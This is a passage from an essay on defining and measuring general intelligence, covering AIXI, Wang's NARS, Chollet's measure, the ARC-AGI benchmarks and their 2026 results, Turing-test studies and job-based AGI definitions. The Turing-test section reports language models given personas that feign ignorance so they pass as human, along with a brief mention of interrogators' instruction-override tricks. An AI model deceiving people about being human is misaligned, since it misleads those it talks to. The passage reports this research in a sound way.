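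The most intelligent agent by this measure is therefore not Turing-equivalent. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. The proof uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and less. An agent can then store AIXI's actions for a large number of early steps in a table and do anything afterwards, because the remaining rewards barely affect the score. Since a finite table can't run arbitrary programs, an agent can in principle be extremely intelligent by this measure without being universal.

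Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. Under some technical conditions, it does at least as well as any other agent within those limits. However, it needs on the order of t × 2^l steps to choose each action. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose a single action. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues later built an approximation of AIXI that samples possible futures and needs far less computation. It learned simple games such as noughts and crosses, but it considers a much narrower class of environments than AIXI does.

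### The choice of reference machine

Turing machines, the lambda calculus and Post's rewriting rules can all describe the same environments, so E is the same whichever we use. But the weights depend on program lengths, which differ between them.

Legg and Hutter point out that switching reference machines has a limited effect on complexity. If one universal machine can imitate another with a 20-bit program, switching from the second to the first adds at most 20 bits to the complexity of anything. This is negligible for a string whose complexity is a billion bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can alter the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

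*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that the choice of universal machine can let a single environment dominate the measure. For any environment, such as chess against a fixed opponent, we can build a universal machine that produces it when given the one-bit program `1`, and runs any other program only if it begins with, say, ten zeros. The machine can still describe every computable environment, but chess has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have less than 1/1000. Deep Blue would therefore score close to the maximum possible intelligence on this machine.

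Leike and Hutter found that AIXI has the same weakness. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, they build a reference machine that gives a very high weight to an environment in which any departure from that behaviour leads to "hell", where the agent never gets any reward again. An AIXI that uses this machine keeps to the behaviour as long as it expects some modest reward from it, so it never discovers that departing from it wouldn't lead to hell. If its task were to predict a sequence of bits, it could keep using a rule that gets a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half.

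Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of machine can rig the measure. In one of their examples, a single environment has a weight of 0.999, and the agent's first action there leads either to full reward for ever or to none. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI, which Hutter himself invented, is a relative theory.

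Nobody has found a good definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude these contrived ones. Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines can imitate each other, and proved that his method has no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short program, and that an ordinary machine can imitate with a short program. This test would probably still admit some contrived machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI keep to a prescribed behaviour whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. If the behaviour is as simple as doing nothing, an ordinary machine should also be able to imitate the contrived one with a fairly short program.

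A different reference machine can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent, so the choice matters more than a choice of units, which never affects a ranking. A ranking based on an ordinary programming language would probably look sensible. But people designed those languages for tasks they care about, so the ranking would look sensible partly because it reflected human interests, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to keep out of the measure.

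### Which environments should count

Even with a natural reference machine, the measure arguably gives too much weight to simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95 per cent of the weight, so a highly intelligent agent that was careless with trivial problems would score badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the same objection with a higher threshold. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but the few below it determine almost the entire score.

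Hibbard doubts that Occam's razor justifies these weights. The razor favours short answers, but the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula serve as questions, and longer programs are harder questions. This criticism seems fair, although Hibbard admits that the weights must eventually shrink towards zero for their sum over infinitely many environments to be finite.

Hibbard therefore proposes a finite set of environments whose programs have a minimum and a maximum length. Weighting all possible worlds equally would be useless because of the no free lunch theorem. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses this theorem to argue that intelligence can only be suited to worlds with regularities. Hibbard would write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because such languages tend to produce worlds more like ours, in which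 similar actions have similar effects.

Ben Goertzel went further in the same direction. His early definition of intelligence was "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and in 2010 he proposed a formal version that he called pragmatic general intelligence:

```
sum over environments μ and goals g of  ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)
```

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal. Both weights depend on what is relevant to the agent's world and purposes, not on the length of a program. For a household robot, a cluttered kitchen could have a high weight even though it takes a very long program to describe. Goertzel also defined an efficient version, which accounts for the computing resources the agent uses.

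This solves the problem of the reference machine by making the choice of weights explicit, but we no longer have one scale for every agent. Two people who disagree about which environments are relevant can both apply Goertzel's formula correctly and rank the same agents differently. In the earlier example, the specialist ranks above the generalist if environment A is the one that matters, and below it if C is. Such disagreement may be unavoidable, but it is at least easier to argue about whether an environment such as a kitchen is relevant than about which of two universal Turing machines is better.

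In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) objects to the framework itself because programs that generate pictures often have no clear environment, goal or reward, which makes it hard to see how the formula applies to them. Ng proposes that intelligence is the ability to produce more examples of a concept after seeing some. A program that has seen pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli would be intelligent with respect to that style if judges couldn't tell its pictures from the originals.

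Legg and Hutter could answer that the judges are an environment and their verdicts are rewards. Conversely, Ng treats reward-seeking behaviour as one more concept that a system can produce examples of. Ng's definition is also so broad that it counts a species producing new generations of offspring as an expression of intelligence, which many people would take as a sign that the definition is flawed.

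### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can compute an agent's exact universal intelligence, because nobody can compute K or try every environment. In 2007 Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments from random programs and testing agents on a large sample. Legg and Veness describe a prototype of such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The C-test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, asked people to continue sequences whose complexity he had calculated. An easy one is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because it alternates between two simpler sequences. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But relatively simple programs turned out to do well on IQ tests, so this kind of test was unsuitable for machines. It also required only prediction,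 not action.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed what they called an anytime intelligence test. It is supposed to work for any agent, slow or fast, and to give a rough score whenever the examiner stops it. They made several changes to Legg and Hutter's measure:

- They replaced K with a complexity that can be computed. It adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program, so a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30.
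- They excluded environments in which an agent can reach a point where nothing it does affects its rewards any more.
- They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and required that an agent acting at random can expect 0. Without this, a careless agent in a generous environment could look better than a careful one in a harsh environment.
- They made the test adapt to the agent. It begins with very simple environments and very short sessions, and moves on to more complex environments and longer sessions.

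If an agent's score is its average reward per action, it can cheat by acting at random until it gets lucky and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by counting fewer actions the longer the agent stays idle. If it takes 20 actions in the first minute of a ten-minute session and then stops, only the first two count. Like the critics of universality, and unlike Legg and Hutter, they think a measure of intelligence should take time into account.

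### People against a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and to a program. The people were PhD students and staff of a university department, aged 20 to 50. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and corrects it after every step.

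Each participant went through seven environments of 3 to 9 cells, shown on the screen as coloured squares. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a fixed, repeating sequence of actions. Good left positive rewards where it went and Evil left negative ones. Nobody told the participants which was which, and the figures' symbols gave no hint. A good strategy was to work out the pattern and follow Good while avoiding Evil. The smallest environment allowed 20 moves and the largest 80, with 350 moves across all seven. The program faced the same environments as the people.

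| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward (possible range −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Both scored above 0, the expected score for random moves. The program's small lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both scored lower when the sequence that Good and Evil followed was more complex, and this correlation was stronger for the program.

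The experiment favored the program in some ways. The experimenters had tried 400 combinations of settings for it and used the best. It also started each environment with a fresh memory, whereas people could carry over mistaken expectations from the previous one. With only 20 people and fairly short sessions, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. Even so, a good test of general intelligence should probably separate university researchers from a program that fills in a table.

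Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough. They mainly suspected the weights given to environments. When simple environments are the most likely, an agent has little opportunity to interact richly, deal with others, or build on what it has learned. They recommended new weights that would favour environments "where intelligence can show its full potential".

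Legg and Hutter had allowed for another interpretation four years earlier. They noted that much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and wondered whether people have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. Someone who accepts their definition could therefore take the result at face value. The experimenters reasonably blamed the test instead, but they could do so only because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, which meant using human intelligence to check a measure that was not supposed to depend on it.

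## Intelligence defined as adapting and learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent on its success and mostly ignores how much time, memory and experience it uses. The AI researchers Pei Wang and François Chollet each made these resources part of the definition of intelligence. Wang defines an intelligent system as one that adapts while short of knowledge and resources. Chollet considers a system more intelligent the less prior knowledge and experience it needs to become good at something new. A universal machine without a program meets neither standard, because it doesn't learn.

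### Working with too little knowledge and time

Wang, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, calls intelligence "the capacity of adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Adapting means learning from experience, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The insufficiency consists of three conditions:

- **Finite:** the system's capacity for processing information is constant, however much it has to do.
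- **Real-time:** every task comes with some demand on time, and new tasks can arrive while the system is busy.
- **Open:** the system has to accept any knowledge or question that its language can express, including ones its designer never expected.

An emergency doctor on a night shift works under all three of Wang's constraints, because her attention is limited, her patients can't wait, and she can't control who comes in. A program that sorts lists doesn't face any of them in Wang's sense, because its programmer knew what kind of input it would get and gave it a method that always works.

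Wang uses this contrast to explain an old joke, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In many AI projects, the designers solve a problem with their own intelligence and write the solution as an algorithm. The computer then runs it, and people complain that this is just programming. Wang thinks the complaint is fair. If we have a reliable algorithm and the time to run it, we should use it, and intelligence is for the remaining problems.

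### Why Wang says this is not computation

In the textbook sense, a computation starts in a fixed initial state, follows predetermined steps and stops in a final state with an answer. The problem it solves is a class of cases, such as all lists that need sorting, and a solution must be correct for every case. If we give the program the same list tomorrow, it will return the same result using the same computing resources.

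Under Wang's three conditions, a system often can't work this way. It has no method that covers every question it might get. It is already doing other work when a question arrives, so it has no fixed initial state. It has no final state either, since new evidence could always improve an answer.

One of Wang's examples, from a 1986 paper by Kugel, applies this looser kind of problem solving to the halting problem. A procedure outputs "no" at once, then runs the given program and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right, although no algorithm solves the halting problem. But while the answer is "no", we may be unable to tell whether it will change.

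Wang's system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), runs on an ordinary computer. It stores statements such as "swans are white" with two numbers, frequency and confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement, and confidence grows with the total amount of evidence. In each short step, NARS picks a task and a related piece of knowledge, draws a conclusion from them, and stores the conclusion in its memory. It reports the best answer it has found so far and may keep searching for a better one.

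An item's priority determines how often NARS picks it. A task with priority 0.8 gets twice as many steps as one with 0.4. Priorities fade over time at a rate that depends on a second number, the durability. If nothing else changes, the expected total processing for a task with priority u and durability d is proportional to −u / ln d. Two tasks that both start with priority 1 initially get equal processing, but one with durability 0.8 eventually gets about four times as much as one with 0.4. When the memory is full, NARS deletes the items with the lowest priority, even though they might have been useful later.

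As a simplified example, suppose NARS has records of eight white swans in Europe and two black ones in Australia, and someone asks how often swans are white. The answer depends on when the question comes:

| When the question comes | Evidence NARS considers | Frequency of "swans are white" |
|---|---|---|
| While it is busy with other tasks | 3 white | 1.0 |
| Just after a question about Australian animals | 3 white, 2 black | 0.6 |
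| When it has nothing else to do | 8 white, 2 black | 0.8 |

NARS receives no new information about swans between these cases. In the second, the earlier question has raised the priority of its information about Australia. Confidence is lowest in the first case, which rests on three swans, and highest in the third, which rests on ten. NARS usually answers a repeated question sooner, because the useful information now has a higher priority.

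### The objection that it is still a Turing machine

Each step of NARS follows a fixed program, so a Turing machine could reproduce everything NARS does. Roger Penrose made a general version of this objection, arguing that if a fixed meta-algorithm controls how an algorithm changes, the two together are one algorithm.

In *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang replies that an algorithm is always an algorithm for a particular problem. A program that learns to translate follows an algorithm for learning, but that doesn't give it an algorithm for translation, since its translation of the same sentence changes as it learns. Whether NARS is computing therefore depends on what we take as the input and the output. Each step is a computation that turns one state of the memory into the next, and the system's whole life is a computation that turns everything it was ever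 told or asked into everything it ever answered. But there is no fixed relation between a single question and its answer, as in the swan example.

Wang adds that people who deny that minds follow algorithms are talking about this middle level. They mean that a person handles the same problem differently on different days. Nobody seems to have argued that a person born again in exactly the same state, with exactly the same experiences, would behave differently.

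Wang is right that a description can fit a program's steps without fitting its answers. But plenty of unintelligent software also isn't textbook computation at the middle level. A web search returns different pages for the same words as its index changes, and an operating system never reaches a final state. NARS also can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Wang's argument is more useful as advice to designers, and here it resembles Sloman's. Turing machine theory offers little help in deciding how a mind should divide its time or what it should forget, which Wang considers the central problems.

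Wang's definition does not include a scale of intelligence. A system could adapt under all three conditions and still be no more capable than a beetle. To say that one adaptive system is more intelligent than another, we need a way to measure how well each learns.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet (2019) proposed such a measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. The measure is instead skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form:

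```
intelligence = average over tasks of

    value of the skill × generalisation difficulty
    ----------------------------------------------
                 priors + experience
```

The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might get. It expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task at the required level:

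- **Priors** are the part of that program that the system already has before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that training offers and the system doesn't yet have, added up over every step.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part that would still be missing if we had the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. If that program also handles the real task, the difficulty is zero.

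Suppose two systems reach the same skill, one after seeing 10 examples once each and the other after seeing the same 10 examples 1,000 times each. The shortest solution is 100 bits long. Both systems start with 20 of those bits, the 10 examples supply 30 more (3 bits each), and the systems have to work out the other 50 themselves.

The fast system absorbs each example at once, so its experience is 30 bits, or 0.3 times the length of the solution. The slow system retains only a thousandth of an example at each showing, so the formula counts the information it still lacks again every time the example is shown. That amount falls from 3 bits at the first showing of an example to almost nothing at the last, averaging about 1.5 bits. Over 10,000 showings, the slow system's experience adds up to about 15,000 bits, or 150 times the length of the solution.

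| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Examples seen | 10 | 10,000 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.3 | about 150 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 1 | about 0.003 |

By this measure the fast learner is about 300 times as intelligent as the slow one, at least on this task. The score depends on how much information the examples contain about the task, not on how many there are. If the fast learner were given the other 9,990 showings, its score would stay the same, because they would add no new information. If the slow learner needed 10,000 *different* examples, its score would probably be even lower, since they would cover more of the task and leave less to work out. A program that already contains the whole solution scores zero, however well it performs.

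The formula leaves out computing power. Two systems that learn equally well from the same examples get the same score, even if one runs on a laptop and the other needs a data centre. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it also relies on uncomputable program lengths, so it can guide the design of a test but can't replace one.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker reasonably doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Someone who learned slowly but eventually made great discoveries would be an awkward case for the definition.

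### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. That keeps the necessary priors small and similar for people and machines. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

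The test remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5 per cent, from a method that continues to train a neural network during the test. Language models made real progress only when they began to reason at length before answering.

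In March 2025 the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps, and people need about 300 seconds for each instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best scored 24 per cent. Commercial models, which aren't bound by the competition's limits on computing power, have since scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second.

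The foundation believes that leading models overfitted both versions, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The model then needs to adapt little to new puzzles, because it has practised on similar ones. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which described a 3 in a grid as green and a 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from practice.

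### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or the aim, so they have to experiment. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public, and the foundation deliberately made the private ones different and harder.

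The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. An AI that needs fewer actions than people can earn a small bonus, and later levels count for more. This version is closer to Chollet's definition than the first two were, because the amount of experience a system uses now affects its score directly. A system that tries everything until something works will get very little credit.

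The foundation says people can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level also excludes players who failed it, so it is somewhat higher than the average person's performance.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the two newer models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78 per cent.

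OpenAI blamed its low score partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the games with a set-up that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the improvement to those two changes. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fair only if every model uses the same standard set-up.

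### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the 55 semi-private games, which it reserves for testing commercial models. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for each setting of how long the model reasons (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

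| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

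In the max-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it used 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "retract10 to2" for moving one of the mechanisms. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that predicted where the guards in a maze would go.

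Other companies' models reached similar scores within weeks. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list doesn't include the harness used, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches the Provider Adapter run. The top scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from near zero to about 100 per cent in roughly six months.

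ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

### What the score counts as experience

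The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent led to an argument about which score better represents Astra's ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the higher score to OpenAI's software. That harness, the Provider Adapter, certainly explains the gap, but it gave Astra no hints about the games and only let it keep its own train of thought between moves, as a person does. At launch, ARC Prize had objected to harnesses that researchers wrote with particular games in mind. One of those raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter worked across the whole semi-private set, so 99.9 per cent is probably the better estimate of how well Astra learns such games. The lower score shows how much worse Astra does when it has to decide after every move what will be worth remembering. ARC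 Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to handle making those decisions.

A harder problem is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gets during the game. Chollet's formula also divides by priors, and Astra's priors include whatever useful knowledge it absorbed in training. The test tries to make those priors irrelevant by using novel games, which works only if nothing in the training data was very similar to the private games. The public games reveal the format, so a developer could generate similar ones for training, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier versions. ARC Prize's report on Astra makes no such accusation, and the private games are harder to imitate. Still, some models' scores suggest how specific this kind of skill can be. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scores 96.5 per cent on the first version and 81.7 on the second, but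 only 2.55 on the third.

The score also doesn't account for how much computing a model uses. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so ARC-AGI-3 omits the time pressure that is part of Wang's definition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", and it plots cost next to the score for that reason. People are still far ahead by that standard. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they finished, and estimates that their brains used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy.

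Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, makes both complaints about today's AI in general. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by Musser in Scientific American, reports Bach's view that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet, or use vast computing power for the simplest query. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better. The point about computing power fits Wang's definition but not Chollet's formula, which leaves computing out. Whether the point about data fits the formula depends on when we start counting experience. If the learner is the finished model, Astra learned these games from less experience than most successful players. If the learner is the training process that produced Astra, all the relevant information in its training data also counts as experience, and the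 total could easily be more than those players had.

A defender of Astra can answer that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution supplied their core knowledge, and the adults who took the test had decades of experience, which for many included video games. This is a fair point, but anything evolution passes on through the genes has to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, while developers train leading models on thousands of times as much text. However, Chollet's formula counts only information that helps with the task. Most of the internet doesn't help in a game about coloured cells, and nobody can calculate how much of the training text was relevant.

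ARC Prize uses two different standards for AGI. Its report on Astra defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is a human-level standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, says AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human". Read strictly, that is a human-like standard. Counting actions can't show whether a system meets it, because two players can learn a level in different ways and still finish it in the same number of moves.

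## Intelligence defined by comparison with people

ARC Prize used people to set the target number of moves in its games. Many definitions of AGI consist entirely of a comparison with people, the only agreed example of general intelligence. The comparison may be of conversation, paid work or a list of mental abilities. In each case, someone has to decide which people to compare the machine with.

### Turing's imitation game

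In the game Turing proposed in 1950, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

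Most later versions of Turing's test replace the man and woman with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince a judge that it is the person. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, call this the species test and Turing's original the gender test. They think the gender test is rather clever, because the judge is looking for differences between men and women and has no reason to suspect a machine.

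Block's table of replies and Searle's Chinese room were meant to show that a machine could pass such a test without intelligence or understanding. In 1995, Hayes and Ford made the more practical complaint that the game rewards imitation. To win, a machine has to hide any talent that people lack and think constantly about the impression it is making, which makes it "an artificial con artist". They mention a winner of the Loebner competition, a yearly Turing test, that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human typing speed. The competition ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

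Hayes and Ford compare making machines imitate people to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Engineers made fast progress with flight once they stopped copying birds. A dog would lose every imitation game, yet dogs clearly have some cognition. A machine with a dog's abilities would be a real achievement.

They also consider the game a badly designed experiment. The machine passes if the judge finds no difference, but a judge may find none because he asked the wrong questions. The machine also gets no credit for partial success, since one odd remark in ten can be enough to lose.

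### Language models in the game

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the species test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online recruitment site. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The study covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

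The systems included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1. Each played some games with a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, and others with a detailed persona. The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who was interested in internet culture, used some slang, kept most replies under five words and did not know much about the world. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human.

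| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell a system from a person, they would pick it as the person about 50 per cent of the time. With the persona, LLaMa's rate was not significantly below 50 per cent in either group, and GPT-4.5's was significantly above it in both. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four.

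The results for ELIZA partly address Hayes and Ford's worry about careless judges, because interrogators who were guessing would have picked it half the time. Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. Turing's prediction implies that the machine would deceive the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time, and both newer models met that standard overall even without a persona.

Jones and Bergen also classified what the interrogators did. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, and in 50 per cent they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most common reasons for a verdict concerned the witness's style of language (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, but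 few did. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. The successful persona exploited this with an instruction to have limited knowledge, which is very close to what Hayes and Ford had predicted. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. Their experiment is good evidence that language models can pass as people in a short chat, but much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because eight messages of small talk cover very little of what people can do.

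### Jobs as the measure

In 2005, AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The programs don't have to pass as human, so an accounting program only has to do the accounting. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, includes the employment test among more than a dozen proposals and notes that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

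OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition of this kind. As Scientific American quotes it, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because it requires machines to outperform people and to work with little supervision, but more lenient because it requires only "most" of the work.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the charter does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. One uncertainty is physical work, which the charter doesn't exclude. Mitchell told *Scientific American* that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at an internet-connected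 computer.

Even with an agreed list of jobs, whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on how the jobs are counted. Suppose an economy has 45 office workers who earn $80,000 each and 55 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. A system outperforms people at all of the office work and none of the manual work. That is less than half of the jobs (45 per cent), but those jobs earn 62 per cent of the wages. Neither figure includes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

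OpenAI's charter gives no percentage or method of counting, so in practice the company can decide when its definition applies. A profit threshold would be easier to check. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper rejects such definitions because a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions.

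Jobs also change, partly because of machines. In 1800 most American workers farmed. A fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters could do most of the economically valuable work of that time without being able to learn anything else. Measuring machines against a fixed list of old jobs can therefore make the test too easy. But people tend to move into work that machines still do badly, so if we update the list, the same machines may pass one year and fail ten years later.

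It would help to fix the date of the list and require a single system to learn the jobs on it, because a simple count of automated jobs would also include those done by a collection of specialised machines. Nilsson himself wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour was 2116. These forecasts are old, but they differ by 69 years for two definitions that sound nearly the same.

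### Levels of performance and breadth

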